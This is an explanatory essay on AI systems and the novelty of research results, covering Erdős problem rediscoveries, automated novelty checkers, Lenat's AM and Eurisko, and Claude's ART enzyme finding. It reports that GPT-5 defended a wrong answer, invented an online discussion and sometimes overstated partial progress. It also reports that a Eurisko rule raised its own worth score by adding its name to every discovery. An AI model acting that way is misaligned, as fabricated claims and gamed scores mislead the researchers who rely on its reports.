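- Problem 515 asks about integrals of a certain class of functions. The paper that answers it proves something more general in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem.
- The solution to problem 1043 is a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper. The reviewer who summarised that paper for a mathematical database overlooked it, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German.
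- The partial answer to problem 750 took an extra step. The problem asks for networks in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links among them. An earlier paper had found networks in which any m points include nearly m that split into two such groups, and the larger group always contains at least half of them.

Searching for a problem's wording would probably miss most of these solutions, but GPT-5 could search from the mathematical statement. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which it presented a wrong reference as a solution, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. Several of the report's authors work for OpenAI, but anyone can check the references. The episode is therefore good evidence that a model can find earlier work that specialists have missed, though it is little evidence of GPT-5's ability to prove theorems.

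The same model can also fail to mention earlier work when nobody asks about it. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan gave GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. At first it defended a wrong answer and invented an online discussion in which one of them had supposedly received that answer. It then produced an elegant, correct proof of a lower bound, and the two researchers found a construction that matched it. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. When someone asked a fresh copy of GPT-5 Pro what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper. By then the researchers knew what the answer should be, but the prompt didn't mention Alon. A separate request for earlier work takes little effort, and here it would probably have turned up Alon's paper before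 they took the result to be new.

### Rediscovery at scale

Google DeepMind's study of Aletheia, two months later, shows how often rediscovery can happen when a system works through a long list of problems. Feng and colleagues sort the 13 solutions that answered Erdős's intended questions as follows:

| What happened | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia located a published solution | 5 |
| Aletheia wrote its own proof, and people then found an earlier solution | 3 |
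| Aletheia solved part of the problem, with no earlier solution found | 3 |
| Aletheia solved the whole problem, with no earlier solution found | 2 |

Aletheia produced its own argument for eight problems, and three of those arguments (38%) were rediscoveries. Further literature searches could raise that share but not lower it. One of the two complete solutions, to problem 652, also follows immediately from results already in the literature.

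A checker that searches only research papers would probably have missed the earlier appearance of Problem 397. Aletheia found a simple counterexample in December 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof system called Aristotle, later found the same one. Somebody then noticed that the problem was nearly identical to one that China had used in 2012 to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces it to the third problem on the first day.

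A result can also lose its novelty while researchers are checking it. Before Feng and colleagues published, others had independently reached the same outcome for five of the 13 problems. One was problem 333, which briefly drew attention on social media because GPT-5.2 Pro had supposedly solved it, although Aletheia had already found the published solution.

Feng and colleagues say that human mathematicians very rarely publish results that turn out to be redundant in this way. They explain that the AI's solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had produced them. They think it highly plausible that people found even the apparently new ones years ago and didn't consider them worth publishing. If so, the rediscovery rate should be lower for famous problems, because specialists would have heard of a solution. Access to the literature matters most for obscure results,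 which are also the ones a system is likely to produce in large numbers.

### How a checker searches

Several groups have tried to automate this search. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, describe a checker for research ideas that uses GPT-4o in most of its steps:

1. GPT-4o extracts keywords from the idea and suggests titles that a similar paper might have.
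2. The checker sends these to Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and also searches for passages that resemble the idea as a whole.
3. A program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It keeps the 100 papers closest to the idea.
4. GPT-4o reranks them by how well they match the idea's purpose, method, evaluation and area of application, and the top ten remain.
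5. GPT-4o compares the idea with the titles and abstracts of those ten and decides whether it is novel, with 15 expert-labelled examples as a guide.

In the last step, an idea counts as novel if it differs from each of the ten papers in its purpose, method or evaluation. A new combination of these, or a new area of application, also counts. One missing paper can therefore change the verdict.

The checker agreed with the experts on 26 of 32 held-out ideas, the 0.81 accuracy mentioned earlier. Without the expert examples, GPT-4o agreed with them on roughly 22. Shahid and colleagues report 13% higher agreement than with the prompt from Si and colleagues' idea generator, but that amounts to one more correct answer out of 32. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o, Si and colleagues' prompt produced only 18 correct answers, so the choice of model mattered more than which of these two prompts was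 used.

The checker's kappa of 0.59 is close to the experts' agreement with each other. The experts were two of the researchers, and their kappa was 0.64 when they used three categories and could draw on their own knowledge, and 0.68 when they used two categories and considered only the supplied papers. But the checker was tested only on ideas the experts agreed on, so its task was easier than theirs. The same experts also labelled both the examples in the prompt and the test ideas, so the checker could have learned their particular standard.

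The 0.81 doesn't measure the quality of the checker's search, because every idea came with a fixed set of ten papers. Shahid and colleagues tested the search separately on 58 ideas that were known not to be novel. The full system recognised 52 of them as not novel. When GPT-4o reranked the papers by general relevance instead of comparing purpose, method and so on, the system recognised only eight of the ideas, although about eight of the ten papers were usually the same. If the result holds up, changing two papers can determine whether a checker recognises that an idea isn't novel. However, a checker that always answered "not novel" would have scored 100% on this test, so the test can't show how many novel ideas the system would wrongly reject with the better search.

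Afzal and colleagues' system follows the same plan for complete papers. It searches for related work, adds the papers the submission cites and keeps the 20 most relevant. It then reads their introductions, organises their methods and claims into an overview of the field, and compares the submission's claimed contributions with that overview.

The system's conclusions agreed with those of reviewers for 75.3% of 182 submissions. It gave a more favourable verdict than the reviewers in about 16% of cases and a less favourable one in 3%. This could be because its search missed relevant papers, which would make submissions look more original, or because the model is lenient in general. The novelty check from Scideator, the system that generated most of Shahid and colleagues' test ideas, reached the reviewers' conclusion in only 22.4% of cases. A checker designed for short ideas may therefore need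 substantial changes before it can assess full papers.

### Crowded and empty neighbourhoods

Density measures estimate an idea's novelty without relying on a model's judgement. They use embeddings to place the idea among millions of published abstracts and measure how densely packed the abstracts around it are. The simplest version takes the average distance from the idea to its nearest neighbours, so an idea far from everything else counts as novel. But papers are packed more tightly in some fields than in others, so the same distance can be large in one field and ordinary in another.

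Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, try to correct for this with Relative Neighbor Density. Their program finds the idea's 100 nearest papers. For the idea and for each of those papers, it calculates the average distance to the 50 nearest papers:

score = percentage of the 100 neighbours whose average distance is no greater than the idea's

An idea scores 80 if 80 of its 100 neighbours have surroundings at least as crowded as its own. The score compares the idea only with neighbouring papers.

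They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel item scores higher than a randomly chosen item that isn't novel. Guessing gives 0.5. In the mixed test, the novel papers came from medicine and the others from machine learning:

| Method | Machine learning | Medicine | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Neighbor Density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Average distance to nearest papers | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
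| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ten related papers | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |

The relative measure solves the problem of comparing novelty across fields. The simple distance did slightly better than the relative measure within machine learning, but worse than chance on the mixed test, because it counted differences between fields as differences in novelty.

However, no expert had compared these papers for novelty. The "novel" papers were recent ones from a leading conference or journal, and the others were among the most cited older papers from the same venues. Those older papers were often very novel when they appeared, but they are now surrounded by similar work because so many researchers followed them. This gives a measure of crowding a built-in advantage. The test mostly shows that the measure can distinguish recent work from old work that became popular.

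Density is also poorly suited to detecting rediscovery. Suppose an idea's 50 nearest papers are all at a distance of 0.30, and one of them is replaced by an exact duplicate of the idea, at distance zero. The average distance falls only to 0.294, so the density hardly changes even though the duplicate shows that the idea isn't new. An offhand remark in a long paper, like the one that answered Erdős problem 1089, may not affect the embedding of the paper's abstract at all. Embeddings can also place the same idea far apart if two fields describe it differently, and nonsense may score as novel because nothing resembles it. Density could help a researcher see where a field is crowded, but it can't replace a search for an earlier paper with the same result.

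### Old methods under new names

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for existing papers that AI-generated research might have copied. They asked 13 experts to examine 50 documents: 36 new proposals generated with Si and colleagues' system, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by the AI Scientist. They told the experts to assume that each document was plagiarised and to look for the source, whereas reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had scored ideas for novelty with no reason to suspect copying.

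The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method corresponds step by step to one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors about every score of 4 or 5, and these authors confirmed the score for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including cases in which the authors could not be reached, the total was 18 (36%).

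Two of the four examples from Si and colleagues were among the confirmed cases. One proposed to measure a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which was the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a 2023 paper under another name. The rest of the method also matched, and the earlier paper's authors agreed with the assessment. The reviewers in the original study had not noticed the overlap, so AI ideas may have received some of their high novelty scores because the reviewers had not read the relevant earlier work.

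Telling people to assume plagiarism encourages them to find it. In four cases the earlier authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. The study also has no comparison group of human proposals, so we don't know how many of those would score 4 or 5 if they were read with the same suspicion. A matching method doesn't prove that the model copied, since it could have reached the same idea from the same background. The 12 confirmed methods are still not new, but these problems make the study weak evidence that models are less original than people.

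Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether automated checks could have caught the copies. GPT-4o rewrote 480 published papers as proposals, disguising the source. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tried to identify the copies under three conditions:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Given the source paper | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| Searching Semantic Scholar | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| From memory alone | 32.7% | 1.3% |

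GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it had written the copies. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, detected none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. All the proposals in these tests were copies, so the tests could not measure false alarms. The figures separate failures in the search from failures in the comparison, and most were in the search.

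### Why retrieval helps in some tests and not in others

Checking a result's novelty against the literature can go wrong because the search misses the earlier work, the model doesn't recognise it, or the model misjudges how much the new result adds.

The figures for GPT-4o allow a rough estimate of how often a search fails. If the model recognised a source equally well however it obtained the paper, its search found the source about 77% of the time (68.5 divided by 89.0). Applied to Aletheia's 13 correct answers, such a search would miss about two of the eight that were already in print. About seven answers would then look new, and about 27% of those would be old. With Claude's search, which on the same reasoning succeeded about 58% of the time, the share would be 40%. These shares may be too high for newer models, since both models date from 2024 and GPT-5's success with the Erdős problems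 suggests that newer ones search better. They may also be too low, because disguised copies of single papers are easier to trace than a side remark in German.

Bloom, Terence Tao and others have begun to post AI literature searches that found no solution on the Erdős site. Bubeck and colleagues describe such a result as a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print. This is useful, but repeating the search adds less evidence than it might seem to, because most tools search the same databases and miss the same exam papers and unpublished notes.

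To test the comparison separately from the search, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, gave novelty checks a fixed pool of up to 20 papers. They disguised each of 95 recent papers in four ways, which produced 380 proposals. A check should reject a proposal when its source is in the pool and accept the same proposal when the source is removed. They also tested 400 AI-generated ideas that had no match in their pools but shared at least one contribution with a paper that researchers published later. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as the judge in all the checks below:

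| Novelty check | Rejected with source in pool | Rejected with source removed | Rejected although researchers later published part of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 95% | 31% | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

All five checks do well in the first column, but that column alone is not enough to judge them. Si and colleagues' filter rejected nearly everything, whether or not the source was available. Two other checks that Liu and colleagues tested accepted all 400 ideas, but one caught none of the disguised papers and the other caught only 22%. Gupta and Pruthi report that Si and colleagues' filter removed only about 1% of proposals when they ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues' later test used a newer model and a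 pool of papers chosen for their similarity to the proposal, and some combination of these differences seems to have made the filter far stricter.

ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own check, divides a proposal into a few claims, such as a problem, a method or a result, and finds similar claims in earlier papers. GPT-4o-mini rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete coverage), and Sonnet 4.6 uses these comparisons to judge whether the proposal is novel. Sonnet wrongly rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas when it used these comparisons, and 11.8% when it read the most similar abstracts instead. CoI-Agent, an existing idea generator, did about as well as ClaimNov once Liu and colleagues allowed for related test items, so comparing individual claims isn't the only approach that works. Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the disguises and the ideas, which may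 have made them easier for it to judge.

ClaimNov also calculates a numerical score, which shows how easily a formula can blur the question. It converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, with each match counting half as much as the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

If one earlier paper covers a claim completely (e₁ = 1) and nine others are unrelated (all 0), the coverage is about 0.5, so the claim counts as half new even though it isn't new at all in terms of priority. The final verdict doesn't depend on this score alone, because Sonnet is also given the individual matches.

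Earlier work is much harder to recognise when it overlaps with only part of a new paper. Liu and colleagues collected 160 conference submissions for which a reviewer had said that a particular earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. They put that earlier paper in a pool with 19 others. ClaimNov ranked it first in only 21% of cases, while simply choosing the paper with the most similar embedding found it in 37%. Both methods did better than the 5% expected from guessing, but they usually ranked another paper first even though the right one was in the pool. Checkers that read only abstracts are at a further disadvantage, since the relevant passage may be in the body of the paper.

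A result can be new even if one of its components is known. The conference accepted 62 of the 160 submissions despite the reviewer's objection. Si and colleagues' filter would have rejected 81% of the accepted papers and 78% of those the conference turned down, while ClaimNov would have rejected 3% of each group. Neither check seems to track what made some of these papers acceptable and others not, though conference decisions depend on more than novelty.

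Retrieval helps most when the right answer depends on whether a close match exists. In Wang and colleagues' machine-learning test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an AUROC of 0.813 with ten related papers and 0.546 with only the conference's reviewing guidelines. Retrieval helps less when the right answer depends on reviewers' judgement of how much originality is enough. Schopf and Färber gave their models about 25 related abstracts for each idea, and the models still scored novelty no better than chance. In Sternlicht and colleagues' tests, five abstracts improved some judges but made almost no difference to Opus 4.6. Abstracts can show that two methods already exist, but a judge also has to know whether specialists would be surprised that they work together.

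## Whether a model's knowledge of a field limits what it recognises as significant

To tell whether a result would surprise specialists, a judge has to know what they expect. It also has to know what other work the result would make possible and what the field lacks. A new way to edit DNA, for example, matters less if biologists already have a dozen good ones. A model that doesn't know these things could produce an important result without recognising its importance.

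Even people sometimes need somebody else's knowledge to recognise what they have found. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, two radio astronomers at Bell Labs, noticed a faint hiss in their antenna that they couldn't get rid of. They understood it only when they heard that physicists at Princeton were preparing to look for radiation left over from the Big Bang.

Penzias and Wilson noticed an anomaly but couldn't at first recognise its importance. A model might instead recognise an important pattern when someone points it out, but never notice it by itself. If it notices many oddities, it also has to rank them so that a specialist sees the best ones first. Missing knowledge could cause a failure at any of these steps, but so could a poor search.

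### A program that scored its own concepts

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, or AM, was an early attempt to have a program decide which mathematical ideas were worth pursuing. Lenat wrote it at Stanford in the mid-1970s. It started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb based on how mathematicians work. Each concept had a score for its "worth". AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it, and always chose the one with the highest priority, which it calculated roughly like this:

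priority = strength of the reasons for the task × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the kind of information sought + 0.5 × worth of the concept)

One of AM's rules was to look for the inputs that give a function its most extreme outputs. AM could already list a number's divisors, so it looked for numbers with very few and found the primes, which have exactly two. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When it looked for numbers with unusually many divisors, such as 12, it found patterns Lenat had never seen. He later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied these numbers in 1915.

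Lenat had set the worth scores of AM's starting concepts himself. When he gave them all the same score, AM made mostly the same discoveries, but only after long periods of aimless searching. His scores seem to have mattered mainly because they directed its search.

AM eventually stopped producing good concepts. Lenat at first blamed its rules, which he had written for sets and which gave poor guidance about numbers. AM could create new concepts but not new rules, so on this account it stalled because it lacked knowledge. Lenat and John Seely Brown added a different explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and created new concepts by making small changes to these programs. Lisp suits elementary mathematics so well that the changes often produced something a mathematician would find meaningful. In their view, AM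 stalled because most changes produced nonsense once the programs grew longer.

*AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (Ritchie and Hanna, 1984) argues that Lenat's description of AM left it unclear how much the program had done by itself. Some published rules used phrases that Lenat had not defined, such as "very similar". Another rule raised the priority of any task involving a concept the user had recently mentioned, so a user who knew that primes were important could have kept AM working on them without meaning to. Lenat and Brown conceded that any system that generates enough short Lisp programs will produce some that an observer can interpret as sophisticated mathematics.

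Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could create and score new rules as well as new concepts. One of its rules quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko found something valuable. The scores depended on which rules were credited with discoveries, so a rule could score highly without contributing anything.

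Simon Colton's HR, a program from the late 1990s, also combined known concepts into new ones, but used more precise measures of interest. Applicability is the share of the available examples to which a concept applies. Novelty is higher when fewer of HR's other concepts sort the examples into the same groups. Complexity depends on how many steps it takes to build the concept. When HR conjectures that two concepts always coincide, it rates the conjecture as more surprising if their definitions have little in common. The user sets the weight of each measure.

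For the numbers from 1 to 10, applicability works like this:

| Concept | Examples | Applicability |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 40% |
| Numbers divisible by their own number of divisors | 1, 2, 8, 9 | 40% |
| Squares | 1, 4, 9 | 30% |
| Even primes | 2 | 10% |

The numbers in the second row are called refactorable. For example, 8 has four divisors and is divisible by four. HR produced the concept, and Colton published it as a machine invention. Here it has the same applicability as the primes, and both would score well for novelty if HR had no other concept that sorted the numbers in the same way. But mathematicians care far more about primes, because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way and a great deal of mathematics depends on this. HR's measures did not include what mathematicians had built on a concept. They also measured novelty only against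 HR's own collection, so they could not show that Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already defined refactorable numbers in 1990 under another name.

### A repeating pattern in virus DNA

A modern language model has read about much of what people have built on primes and most other well-known ideas, so it should be far better than AM or HR at recognising what matters. The best-documented test of this in biology is a search that Anthropic described in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026). Anthropic says its Claude model made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

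In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Bacteria use some of these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists use others as laboratory tools. The researchers explain that ordinary search programs look for relatives of known systems and sort them by features people specified beforehand, so the programs miss anomalies that fall outside those features. A human expert might notice such an anomaly, but no expert can inspect billions of sequences.

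Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, gives the figures from Anthropic's preprint. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions (other reports round this to 950 agents). In each task, one agent did the work and a second reviewed it. They narrowed the search as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
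| Protein clusters in the database | 1.9 billion |
| Clusters of reverse transcriptases that the agents recovered | about 200,000 |
| Families of possible partner genes that they scored | 3,564 |
| Reports that they filed for people to review | 19 |

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that an AI agent found the system during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, the agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then noticed a resemblance to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a row of DNA repeats holds RNA guides that direct an enzyme to its target. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

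Anthropic's scientists named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of three to 21 repeats. In the laboratory, they found that the row produces a set of distinct short RNAs, as a CRISPR array does. Constantin reports that they have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, so ART's function is unknown.

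Ten further runs of the search missed ART, although some models recognised the pattern when the researchers showed them the sequences.

### Who already knew about it

Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had described a reverse transcriptase in a giant virus called MarsHill, as well as the stretch of DNA beside it that codes for no protein. Anthropic did not claim to have discovered the enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports its claim that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the row of repeats and the additional protein as features of a larger system.

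Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers them. He says his group recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had not published this, so a literature search would have missed it. However, Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and many others in the field knew about these systems. If Mestre's account is right, Claude rediscovered ART, which no paper had described.

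Mestre had also used Claude in his work and shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of ART.

This dispute affects what the case shows about knowledge, because if Mythos 5 had learned about the repeats from Mestre's drafts, it would have been recalling a discovery rather than making one. Mestre later told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he can't show it learned about them that way. He now thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

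Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases but, according to The Irish Times, did not describe the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Ritchie and Hanna's objection to AM applies here too. An expert who writes a prompt may steer the search towards places where experts expect to find something, and readers can't tell how much that guidance contributed without seeing the prompt.

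### Is it important?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding preliminary but said it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Outside biologists were more cautious. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. In remarks that Anthropic released, Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating.

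These biologists seem to agree that ART deserves more work, which is good evidence that Claude picked out something a specialist would want to see. But ART's significance depends on what it does. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

Anthropic's announcement mentions several breakthroughs that began when a scientist noticed an oddity, including CRISPR, but it leaves out the many oddities that led nowhere. Significance can also emerge slowly. Japanese researchers described CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and wrote that they did not know the repeats' biological significance. Biologists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool only in 2012. In 1987, even someone who knew all the published literature could not have learned from it that the repeats were important.

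### What Claude needed to know

The agent may not have needed to know much biology to notice the repeats. Yoon and colleagues attribute the observation to internal signals in Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. A model with such signals can detect a repeat without knowing what a reverse transcriptase is, just as a person who can't read Greek can see that a word appears twice.

But DNA contains many repeats, and most would not interest someone looking for new enzymes. Claude's knowledge of CRISPR gave it a reason to investigate this one. Specialists use the same kind of knowledge to see why a pattern might matter. MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* describes how Zhang's team searched for new programmable systems, starting from a structural feature of Cas9, the enzyme in the best-known CRISPR tool. One group of proteins stood out because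 the repeats near their genes resembled those of CRISPR. Neither search shows whether a model would recognise an important system that doesn't resemble a famous one.

The pattern is also easier to recognise in a test than during a search. A researcher who shows a model the right stretch of DNA has already done the search, and the model can infer from the request that there is something to find. The prompt that mentioned reviewers gave Sternlicht and colleagues' judges similar help. A model that passes such a test may still overlook the same pattern in its own output.

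Ranking is the hardest step to assess. The agents reported 19 candidates, and Anthropic's scientists studied one of them, ART, in the laboratory. This shows that ART was interesting, but it doesn't show whether the agents picked the best candidates. The thousands of partner families that they scored but did not report could include something more important.

### Specialist and general models

A direct test of the knowledge argument would take models that differ only in how much they know about a field and ask them which results matter. No one seems to have published one. The nearest evidence on expert preferences comes from Bao and colleagues. Their specialised judge did better than their general one in biology but worse in chemistry, where they had far fewer ratings. That comparison varied how many expert preferences the model learned from, which is not the same as how much biology or chemistry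 it knew.

Some experiments have directly varied how much a model knows about a field, but they tested whether it could predict results, not whether it could judge their significance. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed models and neuroscientists two versions of an abstract, one real and one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the neuroscientists. After extra training on neuroscience papers, one model's accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

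In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo, Sun and Love trained a model only on neuroscience papers. It had 124 million parameters, while large language models have billions, but it predicted results about as well as human experts. Reading a field's literature therefore seems to be enough to learn a good deal about what results to expect. Large general models did much better, though, so size and broad training also matter.

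Predicting results is only part of judging significance. A model that predicts results well can identify a surprising one, but it must also decide whether the surprise is a discovery or a mistake. In this test, the right answer was always the real abstract, and the models chose the version whose wording was more predictable to them. A model that used the same rule to judge new research would favour expected results, even though researchers may learn most from unexpected ones.

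Researchers can also add knowledge by giving a model papers to read, as in the retrieval experiments. Relevant abstracts made almost no difference to Opus 4.6, though they should have helped every judge if missing facts were the main problem. But five abstracts contain far less than a specialist knows, and may contain little about what a field lacks or what its researchers hope to do next.

### Knowledge or search?

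The rival explanation is that models often know enough to recognise an important result but don't look in the right place. The ten failed runs support this. If they used the same model and instructions as the successful run, the model had the same knowledge every time, so knowledge can't explain why only one run found ART. If each run had a 25% chance of finding it, all ten would miss it only about 6% of the time. The chance was therefore probably below 25%, even for a model that could recognise the pattern.

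The agents also processed little text for each candidate. They used 215.6 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, to search about 200,000 clusters of enzymes. That averages about 1,080 tokens per cluster, or several hundred English words, including all planning, programming and reviewing. They can't have read the surrounding DNA closely for more than a small share of the clusters. Finding ART depended on an agent choosing to look at the DNA around that particular enzyme.

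Better tools can solve some such problems without teaching the model anything about the field. Luebbert's *agents in biology* describes a test in which several AI agents had to fetch virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable data set. With a tool designed for the task, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. But these agents already knew what to fetch, and an agent looking for significant results would have to decide that for itself.

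A model can also fail to use what it knows. Noga Alon's earlier paper on error-correcting codes, for example, came up only when someone asked a fresh copy of GPT-5 Pro what it knew about the problem. In such cases, a well-chosen question may help more than further training on the field's literature.

Search can't explain everything, though, because only some models recognised the ART pattern when they saw the sequences. The others may have known too little about CRISPR, or they may have been worse at detecting repeats or at putting the clues together.

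Models can fail to put clues together even when a task requires no specialist knowledge. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but failed to infer that it had to line up the container before pouring to copy the target picture. Both models scored below 1%. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on its standard set-up, so newer models may have much less trouble combining clues.

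The same analysis found that prior knowledge can mislead a model. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted its moves on that theory. A scientific model that knows one famous discovery very well could make a similar mistake by seeing that discovery in every pattern that resembles it. Claude's comparison of ART with CRISPR could still turn out to be an example. The resemblance so far is in the arrangement of the DNA and the short RNAs it produces, and nobody has shown that the enzyme uses those RNAs.
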